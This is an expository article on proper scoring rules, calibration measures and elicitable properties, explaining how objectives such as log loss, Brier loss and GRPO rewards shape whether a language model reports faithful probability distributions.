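# Proper scoring rules and the design of training objectives that elicit faithful distributions

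## What it means to elicit a distribution

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a numerical grade to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best grade, on average, by reporting the probabilities she believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces such rules to meteorology. Economists later used them to draw out people's beliefs, and statisticians used them to fit models to data. To elicit a distribution is to grade forecasts so that the forecaster does best by reporting her whole distribution.

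Each stage of a language model's training also computes a score from the model's output and adjusts the model to improve that score. Some scores train the model to assign probabilities that match how often each answer occurs in the world, but others that look just as sensible train it to give only the most likely answer.

### The rain forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and her employer gives her one point for a correct yes-or-no answer. "Rain" scores 0.7 points on average and "no rain" scores 0.3, so she says "rain". If she holds the same belief every day for a hundred days, she says "rain" every time, although she expects about thirty of those days to be dry. Saying "rain" on a random 70% of days and "no rain" on the rest would lower her average score to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points a day. She hasn't lied, but an employer who sees only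 her answers cannot tell a belief of 0.7 from one of 0.51 or 0.99.

The obvious fix, asking the forecaster for a probability and paying her whatever probability she gave to what happened, rewards her for reporting certainty. If she reports probability q of rain, she gets q if it rains and 1 − q if it does not. She believes the chance of rain is 0.7, so her expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this payment rule the linear score and warn against it "despite its intuitive appeal". An honest report of 0.7 has an expected payment of 0.58, the same as the mixed answers above, because a forecaster who says "rain" with probability q and gets a point for being right also expects 0.3 + 0.4q.

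The Brier loss instead uses the squared error of her report, which is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. Her expected loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which rearranges to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². This is smallest only at q = 0.7. The remaining 0.21 comes from uncertainty about the weather, and no report can reduce it. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. Its expected value also peaks at 0.7, since the slope 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q) is zero only there.

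These are her averages under each scheme when rain has probability 0.7. In the "right answer" column, a report above 0.5 counts as "rain", and a report of exactly 0.5 earns half a point.

| Report q | Right answer (score) | Linear score | Brier loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ |

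### Proper and strictly proper

The *report* is whatever the forecaster or model produces to be scored: a probability, a list of probabilities, a single answer or a sample. A *score* is a number to maximise, a *loss* is a number to minimise, and changing the sign converts one into the other. Papers use "scoring rule" for both. Gneiting and Raftery maximise their scoring rules, while Waghmare and Ziegel minimise theirs and concede that "loss function" would be the better name.

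S(P, y) is the score that report P receives when outcome y occurs. The *expected score* S(P, Q) is the average of S(P, y) when y is drawn from the distribution Q. The score is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. The inequality must hold for every Q because whoever sets the score does not know the forecaster's belief beforehand.

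A score must be strictly proper, not just proper, to elicit a distribution. A score that doesn't depend on the report is proper, as Border observes in *Convexity and incentive design*, but it elicits nothing. Giving one point for a right answer is also proper, since honesty never lowers the expected score. But every report with the same *mode*, the single most probable outcome, does equally well, which is why three rows of that column read 0.70. The linear score is not even proper, because honesty can lower a forecaster's expected score.

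Q can be read in two ways. If Q is what a forecaster believes, the inequality means that reporting Q honestly maximises her expected score. This assumes that she cares only about her expected score, and she may still misreport if she dislikes risk or wants to come first in a contest. If Q is instead the process that generates the data, the inequality applies to learning. The average score over many examples approximates the expected score, so a flexible enough model that maximises a strictly proper score ends up close to the distribution behind the data. Most of what follows about training relies on this second reading, which does not require the model to have beliefs and does not by itself establish that the model reports what it "really thinks".

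*Calibration* is a separate notion that compares a batch of reports with the frequencies that followed. Of the claims given a 70% probability, for example, 70% should turn out true. A weather forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular day.

### From the Weather Bureau to general theory

Probability forecasts of the weather go back at least to W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1905. Border quotes an American critic of the time who thought the public wanted unequivocal forecasts. How to grade probability forecasts was contentious for decades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading systems led forecasters to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect one's grade than to predict the weather. He proposed scoring forecasts by their squared error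 to remedy this.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, illustrated his loss with ten actual forecasts, over which it rained three times. The forecaster's loss was 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice those of the yes-or-no form above and run from 0 to 2.) Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have given a loss of 0.42, forecasting 0.2 would have given 0.44, and forecasting 0 would have given 0.60. The constant 0.3 is perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions, but its loss is more than twice that of the real forecaster, who could tell wet days from dry ones. The Brier loss rewards both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones. Gneiting and Raftery similarly describe the aim of forecasting as producing the sharpest distributions that remain calibrated, where "sharp" means concentrated on few outcomes.

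It is a little unclear who proved what. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good (1952) with proving that the log score is strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956. McCarthy's paper stated without proof that proper scores correspond to convex functions. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as choosing a rule for paying a weatherman that makes him tell "his actual subjective probabilities". He added that a colleague had found an error in the case where only two kinds of weather are possible.

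In 1971, Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery extended the theory to nearly any kind of outcome, and the 2007 journal version of their paper became the standard reference. They attribute the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy (1968).

### Where a model's distribution sits

Brier's forecaster wrote one number on a form, but we can get a distribution over answers from a language model in three ways. A model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. We can therefore use the probabilities that the model gives to its possible outputs. We can also use what the model writes, such as "70%" or a list of options with percentages, or we can run the model many times and count how often each answer appears.

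A model's output probabilities match its sample frequencies when each sample comes from a fresh run, the answer is one token long, and the software doesn't alter the probabilities before drawing. If the software sharpens the probabilities first, the two differ. Longer answers complicate the comparison because many different texts can express the same answer, and one has to add up the probabilities of them all. If the model writes thirty draws in a single reply, they aren't equivalent to thirty separate runs, because each draw depends on the ones before it.

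The distribution a model writes down can differ greatly from the probabilities it assigns to tokens. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probabilities on the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, while a written distribution, or a string of thirty flips in one reply, came much closer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct put probability 0.678 on heads for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. Yet the same model could correctly name the type and parameters of the distribution for at least 90% of targets in five common families.

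The usual measure of such gaps is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, which runs from 0 (equal) to 1 (no overlap). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares ten prompting methods on five target distributions. Eight of the methods drew one sample per call, some with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or an explicit warning about the bias, and the distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. With the other two, the model described the distribution in one reply, as a list of examples or as probabilities, and the distance fell to 0.03.

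Real opinion data show a smaller gap in the same direction. Meister and colleagues asked models to reproduce how groups of people had answered survey questions. GPT-4's average distance from the truth was 0.229 for written distributions, 0.278 for thirty-draw strings, and 0.550 for token probabilities. The token probabilities did worse than calling every option equally likely, which gives 0.363. Part of the strings' error comes from having only thirty draws. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses written distributions because of these results. GPT-4 is an old model, but Arabi and colleagues cite later studies that found the mismatch in many model families. In their own tests, larger models sampled no better than the small one.

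The question of whether a model has learned a distribution is incomplete unless it specifies the percentages the model writes or the samples it produces. A score acts directly only on the output it grades, so training that rewards honest written percentages may not correct the samples, and vice versa.

### What the distribution is about

A report of 70% also means different things depending on its subject. If the claim is that one river is longer than another, the answer is fixed and the 70% reflects ignorance, so more knowledge should push it towards 0 or 100%. We can check such a report for calibration only together with many others at the same level.

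If a loaded coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that knows the coin's bias should still report a 70% chance of heads, and 70% of its samples should be heads if the task is to simulate the flips. Concentrating on the mode is an error here, whereas for the rivers it may be what a user wants from a one-word answer.

A distribution can also describe the views of a population. If 70% of a group favour a policy, the 70% is a share of people, and Meister and colleagues say that no single answer is correct in survey simulation. The theory still applies if we pick a respondent at random and treat her reply as the outcome. A strictly proper score computed on many such replies elicits the shares, whereas an answer key that marks the majority view as "right" elicits the majority view, however narrow the majority.

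### How training grades a language model

Training begins with *next-token prediction*. The model goes through an enormous body of text, and at each position its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Maximizing this score is maximum likelihood estimation. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that this is the log score, which is strictly proper. The log score is also practical because it needs only the probability of the text that occurred, and nobody could list all the texts that might have occurred instead. If a phrase continues with "rain" in 70% of its appearances and with "sun" in the other 30%, the model scores best by giving those two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This elicits a distribution over text, so a model trained on newspapers that exaggerate the chance of rain will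 learn the exaggeration.

Developers usually then train the model on example replies to instructions, using the same log score, which gives an instruction-tuned model. The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model now writes its own outputs, which are graded with a reward instead of the log score, and the update makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. In this setting the model is called a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over the outputs it may produce for a prompt.

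The reward can come from human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the replies people tended to prefer. The policy is then trained to earn high scores from this model, since no one could rate every output by hand. For mathematics or programming, the reward can instead come from a check, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

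Training for reward alone can move the policy far from where it started. Developers therefore often subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward, which grows as the policy moves away from the *reference model*, the model at the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping them can change its value.

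One common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, rewards each one, and subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. (The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards.) Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight get the same reward, every difference is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

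Suppose GRPO trains a policy on the rain forecast, with one point for a correct answer, and the policy already matches the weather, with seven of its ten samples reading "rain" and three "dry". On a wet day the average reward is 0.7, so each "rain" gets +0.3 and each "dry" −0.7. On a dry day the average is 0.3, so each "rain" gets −0.3 and each "dry" +0.7. Since 70% of days are wet, a "rain" sample averages +0.12 over many days and a "dry" sample −0.28. The update therefore moves the policy towards answering "rain" every time, even though its proportions were already right. This is the linear score again, since a policy that answers "rain" with probability q has an expected reward of 0.3 + 0.4q.

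## How proper scoring rules are built and how they differ

### Curves and tangents

Every proper score comes from a convex curve, one that bends upwards like a bowl. Let p be the reported probability of a yes-or-no event such as rain, and q the true probability. The forecaster gets S(p, 1) if it rains and S(p, 0) if it stays dry, so her expected score is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). For each report p, plotting this expected score against q gives a straight line. A forecaster who believes the probability is q should pick the report whose line is highest at q.

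Let G(q) be the height of the highest line at q. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. If the score is proper, honesty reaches that upper edge, so the line for report p touches G at p and never rises above it. That makes it a tangent. The argument also runs backwards. Draw a convex curve G between 0 and 1, and pay for report p the heights at which the tangent at p meets the two ends of the graph:

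S(p, 1) = G(p) + (1 − p)·G′(p)

S(p, 0) = G(p) − p·G′(p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report has a better expected score than the honest one. If G is *strictly* convex, with no straight stretches, then each tangent touches the curve at only one point, and only the honest report achieves the best expected score.

With more outcomes, the curve becomes a bowl-shaped surface over all lists of probabilities, and tangent planes replace tangent lines. The score when outcome i occurs is S(p, i) = G(p) + G′(p)·(eᵢ − p), where eᵢ is the list with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. McCarthy stated this characterisation, and Savage developed it. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version, which allows a score of −∞ when the forecaster gave probability 0 to the outcome that occurred.

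The Brier loss, with its sign flipped to make it a score, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, this curve has height −0.09 and slope 0.8, so its tangent there has height −0.25 at q = 0.7, where the curve has height −0.21. With the sign flipped back, these heights are the losses of 0.25 and 0.21 from the rain forecast.

Giving one point for a right answer produces a V-shaped G, the larger of p and 1 − p. All reports above 0.5 share one tangent, the right arm of the V, so reports of 0.7 and 0.99 receive the same score. Under the linear score, an honest forecaster expects p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. But at 0.7 this curve has slope 0.8, while the line for report 0.7 has slope 0.4, so the line crosses the curve and some other report has a higher expected score. Using the curve's actual tangents instead gives a score of twice the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, minus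 the sum of the squared probabilities. This equals 1 minus the Brier loss summed over both outcomes.

A proper score stays proper if we multiply it by a positive constant, add anything that depends only on the outcome, or add another proper score. Dividing it by something that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, the improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast for a single day is a 0.2 probability of rain. Its Brier loss is 0.64 if it rains and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes errors on dry days count sixteen times as much as errors on rainy days. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 would then get the best expected score by reporting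 about 0.13. The distortion fades as the number of forecasts in the average grows.

### What a wrong report costs

The vertical gap at q between the curve and the tangent drawn at p is the expected score that a forecaster gives up by reporting p when the truth is q:

d(p, q) = G(q) − G(p) − G′(p)·(q − p)

Under a proper score, a forecaster's expected loss is the expected loss of an honest forecaster plus a *Bregman divergence*. The divergence is never negative, and for a strictly proper score it is zero only when the report is the truth. Bregman introduced these divergences in 1967, but Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules*, points out that McCarthy had used them about ten years earlier.

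For the Brier loss, G is the sum of the squared probabilities (up to a constant), and the divergence is the squared distance between p and q, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². For the log score, G(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Its slope in direction i is log pᵢ + 1, and the divergence simplifies to Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), the KL divergence.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. The log score's KL divergence averages over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, so it is infinite if a report assigns zero probability to a possible outcome. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the policy's outputs instead, so it can stay finite even if the policy never produces some of the reference model's outputs.

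Some sensible distances between distributions can't be the expected penalty for a wrong report under any proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that in the large family of "φ-divergences", only the KL divergence comes from a proper score. This rules out total variation distance, which is also in the family, though we can still measure it after training if we know the true distribution.

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The table gives the expected score of four reports. The last column uses the *spherical score*, which is the probability the report gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by the square root of the sum of the report's squared probabilities.

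| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the truth | 0.620 | 1.030 | 0.616 |
| (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) | 0.655 | 1.173 | 0.594 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.667 | 1.099 | 0.577 |
| (1, 0, 0), certainty in the mode | 1.000 | ∞ | 0.500 |

The honest report has the best expected score in every column. A uniform report adds only 0.047 to the honest forecaster's expected Brier loss, while putting all the probability on the mode adds 0.38. The log loss reverses the order of the two middle rows because (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) assigns only 5% to an outcome that occurs 20% of the time.

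### Log, Brier and spherical scores

The Brier loss is at most 2, or 1 in its binary form, and the spherical score lies between 0 and 1. The log score has no lower bound, so one confident mistake can outweigh any number of good forecasts, which is a drawback when some recorded outcomes are wrong.

The same harshness makes the log score useful for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster reports 0.01%. Her expected Brier loss rises by about 0.0001, the same increase as if she reported 49.01% for an event with a 50% chance. Her expected log loss rises by 0.036 for the rare event and by 0.0002 for the common one, a ratio of about 185. Training on Brier loss therefore does very little to make a model distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. The spherical score also penalizes such errors lightly. Its divergence depends on the angle between the reported and true lists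 of probabilities, drawn as arrows, and for a yes-or-no event it is most sensitive to errors near 50%.

A forecaster who dislikes risk may not maximise her expected score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes earlier work on forecasters with a concave utility function, who value each extra point a little less than the last. Of the rules compared in that work, the log score led to the smallest departures from honest reporting.

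### Why only the log score is local

A score is *local* if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The log score is local, but the Brier loss also depends on the probabilities given to the other outcomes. If the first of three outcomes occurs, the reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same log loss of 0.693, but their Brier losses are 0.5 and 0.375.

With three or more outcomes, the log score is essentially the only smooth, proper, local score. A local score has the form s(pᵢ), so a forecaster with beliefs q chooses p to maximise Σ qᵢ s(pᵢ), with probabilities summing to 1. At the best report she can't gain by moving a little probability from one outcome to another, so qᵢ s′(pᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. If the score is proper, the best report is p = q, so x·s′(x) = y·s′(y) whenever two outcomes have probabilities x and y. A third outcome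 can absorb the remaining probability, which lets x and y vary independently. So x·s′(x) is a constant, and s(x) must be a constant times log x, plus another constant.

With only two outcomes, y must equal 1 − x, so the condition is much weaker. The yes-or-no Brier loss meets it, since s(x) = −(1 − x)² gives x·s′(x) = 2x(1 − x), which stays the same when we swap x and 1 − x. Every yes-or-no score is trivially local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

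For language models, locality means that the log score takes little compute on whole texts, whereas a non-local score generally has to be applied one token at a time. It is less clear whether locality is desirable. Bernardo, who proved a version of the uniqueness result in 1979, thought that only the probability a scientist gives to the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and cite atmospheric scientists who want credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, a forecast concentrated on 20 seems better than one concentrated on 35, but the log score gives them the same score if both assign 21 the same probability.

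The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does give such credit. It adds up the Brier losses for the questions "will the temperature be at most x?" over every x. As a loss, it also equals the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the actual outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast. With the first term alone, a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on the median. Subtracting the second term offsets the loss she would otherwise incur by reporting her real uncertainty. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this form needs only samples from the forecast, not its probabilities.

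### Every yes-or-no score is a bundle of bets

In 1989, Schervish found a more concrete way to see how scoring rules for yes-or-no events differ. Imagine a ticket that costs c and pays 1 if it rains. A forecaster who reports probability p must buy the ticket when p is above c, and only then. Compared with someone who knows tomorrow's weather, she loses c if she buys and it stays dry, and 1 − c if she doesn't buy and it rains. If she believes the probability of rain is q, she wants the ticket exactly when q is above c, so no false report can help her.

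If we offer tickets at every price c, with weight w(c), her total loss is the integral of (1 − c)·w(c) from p to 1 if it rains, and the integral of c·w(c) from 0 to p if it doesn't. Schervish showed that, apart from constants and some technical conditions on continuity, every proper yes-or-no score has this form. The score is strictly proper if every range of prices has some weight. Where G is smooth, the weight is its second derivative, so the more sharply G bends at a probability, the more money is at stake in bets near it.

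The Brier loss gives every price the same weight, 2. The log score gives a price c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at a price of 0.01. The spherical score's weight rises from 1 at prices of 0 and 1 to about 2.8 at a price of 0.5. A score that gives one point for a right answer puts all its weight on a price of 0.5.

Someone who believes 0.7 and reports 0.9 has to buy every ticket priced between 0.7 and 0.9, although each is worth only 0.7 to her. Her overpayments total 0.04 under Brier weights and 0.15 under log weights, which are the gaps in the rain table. So choosing a proper score means choosing which decisions matter. If people will act on a model's forecasts only when a risk passes 1%, a score with little weight near 1% is a poor way to train or judge the model.

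### Why calibration is weaker than faithfulness

Meteorologists split the average Brier loss into three parts. Group together all the occasions on which the forecaster gave the same report. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the report and the frequency that followed it, so it measures miscalibration and smaller is better. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or how well the reports separate likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is the Brier loss of always reporting the overall frequency. Then

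Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for any proper score, with that score's divergence in place of the squared gaps.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, which people compute in practice by binning similar reports. It resembles reliability but does not measure resolution. Suppose half of a large set of questions have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The overall frequency is 0.5, so uncertainty is 0.25.

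| Reports on the two kinds of question | Reliability | Resolution | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (honest) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (reversed) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The forecaster who always says 0.5 is useless but perfectly calibrated, so it has the same ECE as the honest forecaster. Its ECE is also better than that of the slightly overconfident forecaster in the third row, who knows nearly everything there is to know. The reversed forecaster has the same resolution as the honest one, because a listener who noticed the reversal could undo it.

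With limited data, an honest forecaster no longer ties but does worse. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider T events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between ⅓ and ⅔. Someone who reports these probabilities exactly never gives the same number twice, so each observed frequency comes from a single outcome and is either 0 or 1. Her ECE is therefore at least ⅓ however large T is. Someone who always says 0.5 pools all the outcomes, and his ECE shrinks like 1/√T.

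Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that with m bins and n outcomes, the honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/n) and the constant forecaster's is of order √(1/n). With 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error is therefore roughly ten times larger. Hartline and colleagues also prove that for ECE and the other standard measures, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes.

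### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, asked whether any calibration measure could avoid this. They call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities at least approximately minimises her expected error by reporting them. They also want it to be *complete*, which roughly means that the average error of correct forecasts shrinks to zero as data accumulate, and *sound*, which means that the average error of wrong forecasts doesn't. Proper scores are truthful but not complete. A forecaster who says 0.5 for every fair coin flip can't do better, yet her average Brier loss stays at 0.25.

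The setting is sequential, so a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast and can use it to lower her calibration error by forecasting dishonestly. Suppose events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event certain not to happen, and an event certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0, 1. Heads and tails rarely come out exactly even, so she usually has a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the flip. If it lands heads, he says 0.5 again for the event he knows won't happen, and if it lands tails, he says 0.5 for the event he knows will. Exactly one of the two events he gives 0.5 then happens in each block, so his calibration error is zero. His Brier loss per block is 0.5, twice that of the honest forecaster.

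A strategic forecaster can beat an honest one on a calibration measure because he knows which past imbalance he has to repair. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore compute a smoothed calibration error on a random subset of the occasions and average it over all possible subsets. The forecaster then can't tell which past outcomes will count, and honest forecasting has an error within a constant factor of the best strategy's. Under every earlier measure they examined, except proper scores, the best strategy did much better than honest forecasting.

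If the forecaster makes all her forecasts before seeing any outcome, a measure can be exactly truthful. Hartline and colleagues propose one that picks a random threshold and splits the reports into those above it and those below. It adds up report minus outcome in each bin, squares each total, and divides by T², then sums the two results and averages over thresholds. Ordinary binned errors also divide by the size of the bin, so a forecaster can reduce the error due to chance by putting her reports into fewer bins. Without that division, chance contributes Σ qₜ(1 − qₜ)/T² to the expected error whatever she reports, and the rest of the expected error is zero if she is honest.

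Honesty has a small advantage under this measure. If we draw T questions at random from the 0.9 and 0.1 kinds, the honest forecaster's expected error is 0.09/T, and always saying 0.5 gives 0.25/T. Both errors go to zero as T grows because both forecasters are calibrated in the long run, and a complete measure must give such forecasters a vanishing error. So even a perfectly truthful calibration measure is a weak training signal for informative forecasts. A proper score is a better signal because it keeps a gap of 0.16 between the two forecasters however large T is.

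Lu and colleagues extended the construction to questions with many possible answers and found another problem. A common test checks only whether a model's stated confidence in its top answer matches how often that answer is right. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.35, 0.15). The variance of being right or wrong is 0.25 for the best answer and 0.2275 for the second best, so a model can lower its expected error by naming the second-best answer with an accurate confidence of 35%. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers fixes this, and rewards for stated confidence in language models use a similar correctness term. Lu and colleagues also compared image classifiers using 5 bins and then 2,000. Changing the number of bins reversed the relation between calibration and predictive quality under the usual confidence error, but not under their truthful errors.

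Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no calibration measure for sequential forecasts can be complete, sound and exactly truthful, even when the outcomes are independent. Their simplest example, for measures that ignore the order of events, is a run of fair coin flips followed by an equally long run of certain successes. With ten of each, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten flips fail. If that happens and the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 through the certain successes, half of her twenty forecasts of 0.5 will have been followed by a success, and she will look perfectly calibrated. She can be honest on every other history and score the same there as an honest forecaster, so complete honesty is never quite optimal. The incentive to be dishonest can be very small, though. Gokul and colleagues start from an ordinary calibration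 error, subtract an allowance for chance, and add the Brier loss with a small weight. Honesty then comes within a factor of the optimum that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows.

Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found that truthfulness also conflicts with usefulness. They call a calibration measure useful if a low error guarantees that anyone who acts on the forecasts does nearly as well as with the best constant forecast in hindsight. No complete measure can be both useful in this sense and truthful, because a slight change in a forecast can cross a threshold and flip a decision. The conflict mostly disappears if small random noise perturbs the true probabilities, so that they rarely fall exactly on a threshold.

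### Limited data and imperfect models

Properness concerns the expected score under the true distribution, but training uses a finite sample. The report that maximises the average score on a sample is the sample's own frequencies. An event with a 5% chance has about a 60% chance of never appearing in ten observations, and a model flexible enough to fit those ten perfectly would then give it a probability of 0%. If every prompt in a training set appears only once, the best possible score on that set comes from giving probability 1 to whatever text followed. Strict properness does not prevent this memorisation, so the developer needs more data or a model constrained to treat similar prompts alike.

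Telling good forecasters apart also takes time. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 every day, and one forecaster reports 0.7 while another reports 0.6. The first forecaster has the lower Brier loss whenever it has rained on more than 65% of days. After 100 days, she has only about an 84% chance of being ahead, and it takes around 230 days for that chance to reach 95%. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) compares proper scores by how many past forecasts and outcomes each needs to pick out the perfect forecaster with a given probability.

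All strictly proper scores give the best expected score to the true distribution, but they can rank wrong reports differently, as the two middle rows of the three-outcome table show. The choice of score therefore matters when a model can't represent the true distribution, even with infinite data. A model that could produce only those two reports would end up with (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) if trained with the Brier loss and with the uniform report if trained with the log score. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such differences in ranking as unavoidable, so whoever chooses the score has to decide which errors matter.

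*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that we can't say definitively which of two imperfect forecasting systems is better without some further criterion. In an example in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), changing one parameter of the scoring rule reverses the ranking of two models.

In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) tested time series models on simulated and real data. They found that training on the score later used for evaluation helps only when the model is close enough to the true process for the score to reward what it is designed to reward. Extreme values are a problem for every proper score. For numerical outcomes, Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that, under weak conditions, there is always a forecast whose expected score is arbitrarily close to the best possible but which is wrong about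 how quickly the probability of very large values falls.

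## Which properties of a distribution a loss can elicit

A strictly proper score elicits a forecaster's whole distribution, but people often want only one number from it, such as an average, a margin of error or the most likely answer. A *property* is a rule that gives every distribution a value. A loss elicits a property if, whatever the distribution, reporting the property's value gives a lower expected loss than any other report. A property is *elicitable* if some loss elicits it. In machine learning terms, we can find an elicitable property by solving a regression problem (*The Scope of Multicalibration*, 2023). The mean and the median are elicitable, but the variance and the entropy are not.

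### Matching losses to properties

Suppose a repair takes 1 day with probability 0.4, 2 days with probability 0.3, 5 days with probability 0.2 and 20 days with probability 0.1. A customer wants a single estimate r. The best estimate depends on how the customer penalises its distance from the actual time y.

| Loss | Penalty | Property elicited | Best report here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | squared distance | mean | 4 |
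| Absolute error | distance | median | 2 |
| Pinball loss at 80% | 0.8 × distance if y is above r, 0.2 × distance if below | 80% quantile | 5 |
| Asymmetric squared error at 80% | the same weights on the squared distance | 80% expectile | 7.7 |
| Absolute percentage error | distance divided by y | median after weighting each outcome by 1/y | 1 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if r = y, otherwise 1 | mode | 1 |

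Under absolute error, raising r slightly increases the loss for every outcome below r and decreases it at the same rate for every outcome above r, so the best r has half the probability on each side. Under the pinball loss, raising r increases the loss at a rate of 0.2 for outcomes below r and decreases it at a rate of 0.8 for outcomes above r. These effects cancel when 80% of the probability lies below r. Squared error changes at the rate 2(r − y), which averages to zero when r is the mean. Expectiles generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median. The expected zero-one loss is 1 minus the probability of r, so the mode minimizes it.

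This also explains why the linear score failed on the rain forecast. Let q be the forecaster's reported probability of rain, and code rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The linear score is the probability she gave to what happened, which equals 1 minus the absolute error between q and the outcome. Her best report is therefore the median outcome, which is 1 when the probability of rain is 0.7. The Brier loss is squared error, so her best report under it is the mean, 0.7.

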